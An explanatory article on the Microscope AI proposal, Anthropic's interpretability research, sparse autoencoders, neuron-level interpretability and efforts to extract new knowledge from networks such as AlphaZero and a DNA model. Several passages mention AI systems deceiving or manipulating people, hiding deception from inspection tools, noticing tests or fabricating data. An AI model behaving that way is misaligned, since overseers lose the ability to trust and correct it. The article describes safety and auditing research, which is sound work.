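# Microscope AI in later interpretability research, including sparse autoencoders

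## What was Microscope AI, and did Anthropic's interpretability team keep it as a goal?

Microscope AI is a proposal for using a powerful machine-learning system without letting it act. Developers train a neural network to predict some body of data, and researchers look inside the network to find out what it has learned about the world. People then decide for themselves how to act on that knowledge. The idea came from Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team at OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where he has continued to work on interpretability.

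A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, so nobody knows at the outset what they mean. For any given input, each layer of the network produces another list of numbers, its activations. Researchers search the activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a photograph. The network usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations (a weighted mix of several neurons). Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Microscope AI depends on this research because people can't learn from what a network has learned unless they can understand its internals.

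### The 2019 proposal

The main early account of Microscope AI is second-hand. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described Olah's views after much back-and-forth with him, but warned that the description was his own interpretation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) In this account, people train a predictive model on a large amount of data, use interpretability tools to work out what it has learned, and use the findings to inform whatever they want to do in the world. Hubinger left open whether a person or an automated process would do the last step. Automating it would lose part of the benefit, since a machine would again be choosing actions.

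Olah's favourite illustration was Google Translate. A user types in a sentence and gets back a translation, so all the value is in the output. People in the field call systems like this "tools" or "oracles", because they exist to give useful answers. To translate well, though, the network must have learned a great deal about grammar, idiom and how languages correspond, none of which the user sees. The microscope counterpart would be an interface to that knowledge, which a linguist could study for years without asking for a translation.

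Olah had already made a similar comparison in a 2015 essay on visualising what networks learn, which Hubinger quotes. He likened a network to a telescope and the data to the stars. Looking through a telescope teaches us something about the telescope, but what we learn about the stars is more remarkable. Olah also held that understanding a model has to involve understanding the data it works on. If he is right, any real success in interpretability yields some knowledge of the world as a by-product, though people may already have had that knowledge.

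The reason for going to this trouble is safety. In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their consequences, and a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it. Neither a microscope nor an oracle takes actions, but people read an oracle's answers and act on them, so an oracle could in principle come to manipulate people by choosing answers for what they make people do. A microscope avoids this risk too, because nobody relies on its outputs. During training the outputs only have to match existing data, and afterwards researchers study the inside of the model. To deceive a reader, a system has to represent in some way how its output will affect the reader, and nothing in the training of a pure predictor rewards that.

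The strength of this argument depends on how the network is trained. Prediction looks a good deal safer in this respect than reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), but nobody has shown that a very capable predictor could not develop aims of its own. The argument also depends on the tools showing what is really in the network, not just something plausible.

Olah listed four uses of interpretability for Hubinger in order of importance, with auditing first and microscope AI last. In auditing, developers would use every interpretability tool they have to check what a system learned before releasing it. If it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Hubinger calls this a mulligan, after the golfer's free second shot, and notes that it helps only as long as the system is not actively deceiving the tools. Olah's team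 at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The second use was deliberate design, in which engineers build systems from an understanding of why they work instead of by trial and error. The third was feedback on process, in which developers would reward a model during training for reaching its answers in the right way, at the risk of teaching it merely to look right under inspection.

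Olah also doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. A company with an agent can let it act, while a company with a microscope has to extract the knowledge and understand it before acting. He mostly agreed with the writer Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" and expected agents to win by default, so he was mostly betting on the other uses. But he still had some hope for microscopes. The machine-learning field might turn away from agents, towards design and understanding, or the strongest coalition of AI developers might have a long enough lead, and good enough tools, to stay with microscopes for some time while it worked out how to make agents safe.

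Microscope AI also faces a difficulty that matters less for auditing. Olah expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because stronger models seem to form cleaner concepts; he found the image classifier InceptionV1 more readable than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to last until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people. Auditors could still benefit from the gains before that point, but someone hoping to learn what no human knows would need to understand the alien concepts that come after it. Hubinger was more hopeful and thought that a human inspector with AI assistance might keep readability from declining.

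### Stated aims from 2020 to 2025

In March 2020 Olah's team began a series of articles on "circuits", small groups of features and the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying circuits rigorously, neuron by neuron, much as biologists study cells. Its stated aim was to understand networks, and it did not present this work as a way to replace agents. It mentions learning about the world in a parenthesis, as some researchers' hope that people might learn better abstractions from models.

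Their example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that they named high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of their patch of the image has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. The team had not anticipated the feature, but once they understood it, it made sense as a way to find the edges of objects. They called it "perhaps" a small success. "Small" seems right, because the feature is a visual cue that people had not thought to describe, found in a network that classifies photographs.

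Olah discussed the idea at much greater length in 2021, shortly after the move to Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he described microscope AI as another form a powerful system might take, alongside agents and oracles. He thought it would be harder to achieve than either and "probably less competitive in some sense", but he found it "really beautiful".

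Olah's reasons had changed a little. In the 2019 account, microscopes are appealing because they avoid the dangers of agents. In the interview, he worries about a future in which AI is safe and people are happy but irrelevant, living in a world they don't understand, and he hopes for something more humane. He also describes microscope AI more loosely, saying it might allow people to understand the world better or might share its understanding with them. A system that shares its understanding by telling people things is close to an oracle, and the 2019 safety argument does not apply to it.

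Olah also described several degrees of success. In the best, which is Microscope AI, people understand a very powerful system so thoroughly that they become smarter themselves. In the next, they understand it well enough to be confident that it is not lying to them or manipulating them. They might instead understand only one aspect of it, such as whether it is being manipulative right now. Even without that, inspection might still catch some problems. All but the first are ways of checking models. Success looked distant at the time. He told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

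Two years later, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the team's long-term hopes, named two end goals, and Microscope AI was not one of them. The first was safety, which Olah called the "north star". He wanted to be able to support claims such as that a model will never lie. He suggested that a complete set of a model's features might give researchers something to go through one by one, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative. Superposition stood in the way, because networks seem to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. The second goal was beauty and curiosity. Olah believed that the structure inside networks would deserve study even if safety concerns were less pressing.

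Olah found beauty in the networks themselves, which he likened to the products of evolution. He did not propose using them as instruments for studying something else, or building microscopes instead of agents. In the note, "microscopic" refers to the scale of the work, which starts from single features and weights and builds upwards. He came closest to the older aim with universality, the hypothesis that the same features form in many different networks. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features", from which people would surely learn something about images as well as networks. But Olah valued universality because it would let work on one model carry over to the next.

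In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), written for a wider public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an "MRI for AI". This scan would have a high probability of finding a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, its weak points against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), and its other strengths and flaws. The aim was plainly to check models, and he gave Anthropic's target as reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei assumed that companies would deploy powerful, autonomous systems. He thought people could steer the technology's progress but not stop it, and he wanted interpretability to mature before the arrival of AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027. Olah had presented microscopes as a way to avoid building such systems, whereas Amodei saw interpretability as part of what would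 make it acceptable to run them.

Amodei wrote two sentences about gaining knowledge of the world from AI models. He said that AI predicts DNA and protein data well, but often through patterns that people find hard to understand and that give them no biological insight, and that recent papers had made it clear that interpretability can help. He listed this among the drawbacks of opaque models, along with mortgage lenders being unable to use a model because the law requires them to explain their decisions.

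### How the network became the specimen

The 2019 proposal was to use a neural network as a microscope for studying the world, whereas Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of March 2025 used the term for tools that study the network itself. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes an attempt to build "a kind of AI microscope" to identify patterns of activity inside Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also compared their tools to a microscope, acknowledging that the tools were limited and gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wanted to reverse engineer models to understand them better and "assess their fitness for purpose".

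For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku is given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it completes it with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from those, together with features for "capital", to the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers learned that the model evidently goes through Texas as an intermediate step and does not rely only on a memorised answer, but they learned nothing new about geography.

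The word "microscope" changed its meaning gradually. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had already compared visualisations of networks to the first views through early microscopes, with the inside of the network as the newly visible world of cells. Even the 2015 telescope passage covers learning about the network as well as through it, since Olah remarks there that a scratch on the lens becomes highly visible to the person looking through it. By 2025, the tool-as-microscope sense was the ordinary one at Anthropic, and it also appeared in the press. Perrigo's TIME report on the March papers, *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, gave Olah's ultimate goal as a "holistic account" of the algorithms inside a model, which he hoped would help to answer whether models are safe, whether people can trust them in high-stakes situations, and when they are lying.

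The older aim survived at Anthropic in a smaller form. In their general summary of March 2025, Anthropic's researchers noted that interpretability had found uses in medical imaging and genomics, where analyzing a scientific model can give new insight into the science. That July, Sam Zimmerman stated the aim more fully in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which reviewed work on models of proteins, DNA and gene expression and hoped to use interpretability "as a microscope of sorts". Zimmerman credited Olah's 2015 writing for the idea that a model has to develop some understanding of data to predict it well, and that researchers may be able to extract that understanding. Zimmerman ended by imagining that the distinction between interpreting AI and understanding biology might one day disappear.

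This is Microscope AI as a scientific method, without the plan to avoid building agents. A model that predicts protein sequences would not be used to run a company or a weapons programme, so the choice between microscope and agent hardly arises. The note is also informal. Anthropic's team asked readers to treat the collection it appeared in like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and Zimmerman was mostly reviewing other groups' papers, which the team had discussed at a lunch in December 2024.

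In 2026 the team worked mainly on Claude, and the practical use it gave for that work was auditing. Anthropic's research page that May described the team's mission as understanding how large language models work internally, as a foundation for making AI safe and beneficial. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to turn activations into readable text and used the method for auditing, including an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. This fits the order of importance that Olah gave in 2019, with auditing as the first goal all along and microscope AI as a long shot.

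Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a technique for listing words that a model is disposed to use but has not written. The researchers presented it as a practical way to catch a model that has noticed a test without saying so or is fabricating data. One result would have suited Microscope AI as conceived in 2019. When the model processed only the letters of a protein sequence, the list included the protein's biological function. The researchers reported this alongside a bug in some code and a case of faked search results, as evidence of what goes on inside Claude, and drew no conclusion about the protein.

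## How do sparse autoencoders work, and can they list everything a model represents?

It is hard to read what a network knows from single neurons, because many of them respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

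### Superposition

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, activations are points on a plane. Two features could have a neuron each, and three can still fit if their directions point 120° apart. Suppose each direction has length 1 and the first lies along the first neuron's axis. That neuron's activation is then 1 when the first feature is present alone and −½ when either of the others is. An activation of ½ could mean the first feature at half strength, or the first and second features together. These two cases are different points on the plane, but nobody could tell them apart from the first neuron alone.

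The arrangement works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel out, leaving no signal in the layer. Real layers have far more room because their thousands of dimensions allow enormous numbers of almost perpendicular directions.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained why with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word correctly but must guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss (a measure of how badly it predicts) is ¾ ln 3, or about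 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. The team stopped trying to build language models without polysemantic neurons and concentrated on separating the features in ordinary models after training.

### The method

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that does this untangling. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text and save the activations of one layer. They then train the SAE to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Its encoder decides how strongly each feature is present:

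fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned direction to look for, bᵢ is a learned threshold (a "bias"), and the maximum turns negative values into zero. The decoder then adds up the features' own directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in those amounts, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the saved activations:

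loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The other term penalizes every feature in use, and the researchers choose λ to set the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons.

For the three directions on the plane, suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and has no biases. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's in much this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The dot product of any two of the directions is −½, so if the activation is 2d₁, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. It then sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder returns exactly 2d₁.

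If the activation is d₁ + d₂, the encoder computes 1 − ½ = ½ for the first feature, the same for the second, and −1 for the third, which becomes zero. The decoder returns ½d₁ + ½d₂, so the SAE has found the right features at half their true strength. Since d₁ + d₂ has length 1, the missing half has length ½ and the squared error is 0.25. The overlap caused no error when one feature was active, but it makes both readings too low when two are. This is why the method needs features that are rarely active together or that overlap very little.

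A slower algorithm that searched for the best combination would get d₁ + d₂ right. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model cannot use. An SAE is built much like the model's own layers, so it should have similar abilities.

The penalty also makes the SAE rebuild features too weakly. Suppose the strength c of the first feature could take any value when the SAE rebuilds 2d₁. The loss would be (2 − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 2 − λ/2, slightly below the correct value of 2. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) believed that this "shrinkage" significantly harmed SAEs of any size.

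Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. After training, they collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and a person or a language model writes a description of the feature. Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions by asking a language model to predict, from the description alone, where the feature would be active in other text. SAE features scored better on average than neurons, random directions and directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last. Individual scores varied widely. Of the first five features in one dictionary, the feature for the letter "W" scored 0.55, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than making no prediction.

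### The hope of a complete list

In their 2022 work on toy models of superposition, Anthropic's researchers explained why a complete list of a model's features mattered to them. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests can't provide that confidence, because they show only what the model does on the inputs tried. With a complete list, researchers could make claims about everything the model computes, and might find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. This hope, which Olah raised again in his 2023 note, came to be known as enumerative safety.

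For Microscope AI, the same list would be something like a table of contents for the model's knowledge. A reader could look through it for concepts that people don't have.

Even a complete list of a model's features would be only a step towards safety. Templeton and colleagues found features for secrecy, treachery and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, which did not surprise them because the model had been trained on many stories and articles about such things. A model can have features for lying without telling lies. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know when these features become active and how the model uses them, which requires understanding its circuits as well as its features.

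### Larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues began with about the simplest language model they did not understand, which had one layer, with 512 neurons in the part they studied. They trained SAEs on eight billion saved activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and examined one of 4,096 features in detail. Most of its features seemed readable. They also looked for a single number for judging whether an SAE was working, like test loss for an ordinary network, but found nothing satisfactory.

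It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

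Some features were abstract. One responded to many kinds of error in computer code but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Another responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Experiments like this are good evidence that the model uses particular features.

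These results don't show that the list of features is complete, so the team tested that separately. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked. The researchers gave it prompts about individual boroughs, took the five most active features for each prompt, had the model describe them, and asked a human rater whether any description identified that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

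Whether a chemical element, city, animal or food had its own feature depended largely on how often its name appeared in the training text. The team estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion working features. An SAE may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together pick out New York City. But someone searching the list for New York City wouldn't find it. This is a particular problem for Microscope AI, because knowledge that people lack is unlikely to be among the most common topics in a model's training text.

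Larger dictionaries also brought diminishing returns. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, leaving about 12 million working features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were still "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding the rest, across all layers, would take much more computing power than training the model did. They had no estimate of the total and no way to tell when they had reached it.

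Even the partial list of 12 million working features would take one person about a hundred working years to review, at one minute per feature. Language models can describe the features instead, but then the auditor has to trust their descriptions.

### Is there one list to find?

More computing power would help with missing features, but it might not settle what counts as a feature. The smallest Claude dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Cunningham and colleagues saw the same kind of splitting on a small scale, with one feature for many apostrophes and separate ones for those in words like "I'll" and "don't". Splitting need not mean that either dictionary is wrong, since they can describe the same model at different levels of detail. But the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary and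 on λ, which Templeton and colleagues had no principled way to choose. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did find similar features in different models, and took this as a sign that features are more than an accident of one network.

Lewis Smith has questioned a deeper assumption, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network does consists of features, each with its own direction, and operations on them. The claim that some concepts have directions is much safer. A system can have a reliable tendency that no part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early, although no line of its code sets this as an aim. If a language model had a tendency to mislead people that was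 likewise not represented anywhere in it, an auditor could read a perfect list of its features without finding that tendency. This seems the most serious objection to enumerative safety, because no improvement in SAEs would answer it.

Features may also have more complicated shapes. A network could represent the angle of a line as a position on a circle, and an SAE would have to split the circle into separate directions. In a note in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team said it thought most of its work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations did not add and scale as the theory requires.

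Another worry is that SAEs can find readable features even in networks that have learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found, using standard statistics of the time, that parts of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argued that interpretability has the same problem. SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. An SAE feature could then show something true about the text without showing anything the network had learned.

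Some features can still reflect what a network has learned, since a random network has no concept of the Golden Gate Bridge to find. But average readability scores, which researchers had often used to show that SAEs work, are weak evidence unless the same method does clearly worse on a random network. Méloux and colleagues wanted researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to ask whether the data were enough to identify a single explanation.

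### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons, which SAEs were meant to replace. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a model's MLP layers (the blocks between its attention layers) describe its computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had worked with Olah on the original circuits research. In October he argued in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that he and the rest of the field had misread the early evidence for superposition.

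Much of his case concerns InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. When he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the data and size the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. He now thinks that most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

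He gave a rough estimate for the open language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He called the essay a working hypothesis and warned that the figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on how one defines a single job.

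The essay drew much praise and some sharp criticism. Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), reported three sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

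Potts's complaint has lost some of its force because measurements followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert blocks for each input, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model using a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage or a random one.

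*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provided independent support by examining what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires in passages about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This helps explain why Templeton and colleagues, who judged neurons by what activates them, found them much harder to interpret than SAE features.

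Hilton's figure may still be compatible with all this, because researchers could know the main function of most neurons and still be unable to explain most of what a model does with them.

Legible neurons would still solve some of the problems with SAE dictionaries. A model has a fixed, known number of neurons, so researchers could tell when they had described them all. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so the list would not depend on the size of a dictionary, and no reconstruction error would be left unexplained.

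A list of neuron descriptions would still be a list of parts, and it would not cover everything the model represents. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly stand for related concepts, so a reader can follow how the model recalls the fact, but no single entry would state it. The descriptions are also incomplete. When Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired, and they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. The task also doesn't get smaller as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest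 Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Enumerative safety also has to cover situations that nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) recalled in reply to Goodfire that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. Researchers describe a neuron based on the text on which they saw it fire. If the neuron does something else on an input unlike any of that text, its entry in the list will be wrong.

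## Has anyone learned something new about the world by looking inside a network?

Researchers can make a network's features readable without learning anything about the world. To count as a success for Microscope AI, a study should produce knowledge that people did not already have, and that knowledge should come from the network's internals rather than its outputs. People should be able to state it in human terms, and it should hold up on new data or help people perform better.

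Many studies find a feature for something experts already know, in a network that nobody taught about it. Rediscovery like this is a good way to check a method, because the researchers know what a right answer looks like. For example, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations, and found that AlphaZero had learned many concepts that chess players already knew.

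Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about discovery in their large review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define microscope AI much as Olah did, but leave out his plan to use microscopes in place of agents. In their view, if an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in some science, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people don't know.

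A system can also outperform people through sheer computing power, or by combining many weak signals that people know individually. So although superhuman performance is a good reason to look inside a network, there may be no new idea to find. One of the review's examples, in which a language model turned psychology articles into a causal graph, seems to depend on the model's written output rather than its internals.

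### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The most direct attempt to teach people something from inside a network is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They did not use SAEs. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The team looked for a direction v in the network's activations that was more strongly present along the preferred line:

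v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that fit, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero.

The researchers searched where new ideas seemed most likely. They picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also focused on two late layers where activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games (in one layer, 8,269 compared with 7,857).

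This produced many candidates, so the team filtered them by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It learned more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

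Next they tested for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from a limited set of directions drawn from AlphaZero's games, and again from a set of the same size drawn from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set rebuilt its direction more accurately at every size they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. This is a rough test, since it compares how AlphaZero's network represents the two sets of games. A concept could pass even if some human players had thought of it but rarely used it.

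Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the human study. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

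All four improved. Out of 12 puzzles, one went from solving 0 to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Results rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. It should be at least 0.3 if the eight rises and two falls were in whole puzzles.

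A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because the lesson prompted them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway. They present the study as a proof of concept.

The lack of a control also makes it hard to say how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from looking inside the network. They studied AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs. The network's internals were used earlier, when the concept directions determined which puzzles belonged together. A second group could have studied equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games, chosen without those directions. If that group had improved just as much, looking inside the network would have added nothing. The team ran a comparison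 like this on the student networks but not on people.

One concept shows what the grandmasters may have learned. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. Several moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which breaks the usual rules about the value of pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn weren't there. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two afterwards.

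The two plans have something in common that is hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term goals, but they admit that it may not be clear why this forms a single concept. The players may have learned it from examples, as they learn many things in chess. Examples can pass on real knowledge, but they don't provide a statement that someone could write down and check.

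Other evidence suggests the wording problem may be general. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. Olah had expected very capable networks to form concepts alien to people, and these results look like a mild example.

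### A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, including some from dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help to regulate genes. Its researchers then built an Alzheimer's classifier on top of Pleiades, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half of them had the disease. The classifier worked well, but nobody knew what in the data it was using.

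Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes found good information about each fragment's methylation and length in the last layer of Pleiades. The probes couldn't show which of the two the classifier relied on, so the researchers trained an SAE on that layer and traced the classifier's decisions back to the SAE's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's.

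They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. They resampled the training data a hundred times, kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90% of the samples, and fitted a simple statistical model to them. They tested the model on 25 people from a separate group of patients and controls.

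The model scored 0.78. This is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. A model built the same way from methylation scored 0.55, and one built from estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54. Combining all three kinds of measure gave a score of 0.84. On a Parkinson's data set the final classifier scored 0.51, which suggests it had not simply picked up a general sign of brain disease.

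The result's main strength is that it can be stated in human terms, since a doctor can measure the length of a DNA fragment and understand it without a neural network. It is also fairly new. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, but according to Goodfire, nobody had applied them systematically to Alzheimer's.

Looking inside the network gave a reason to try fragment length first. Someone who had already thought of trying it could have built the same simple model without looking inside Pleiades. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which seems a fair description, since there are many things to measure in blood and a good guess about where to start can save a lot of work.

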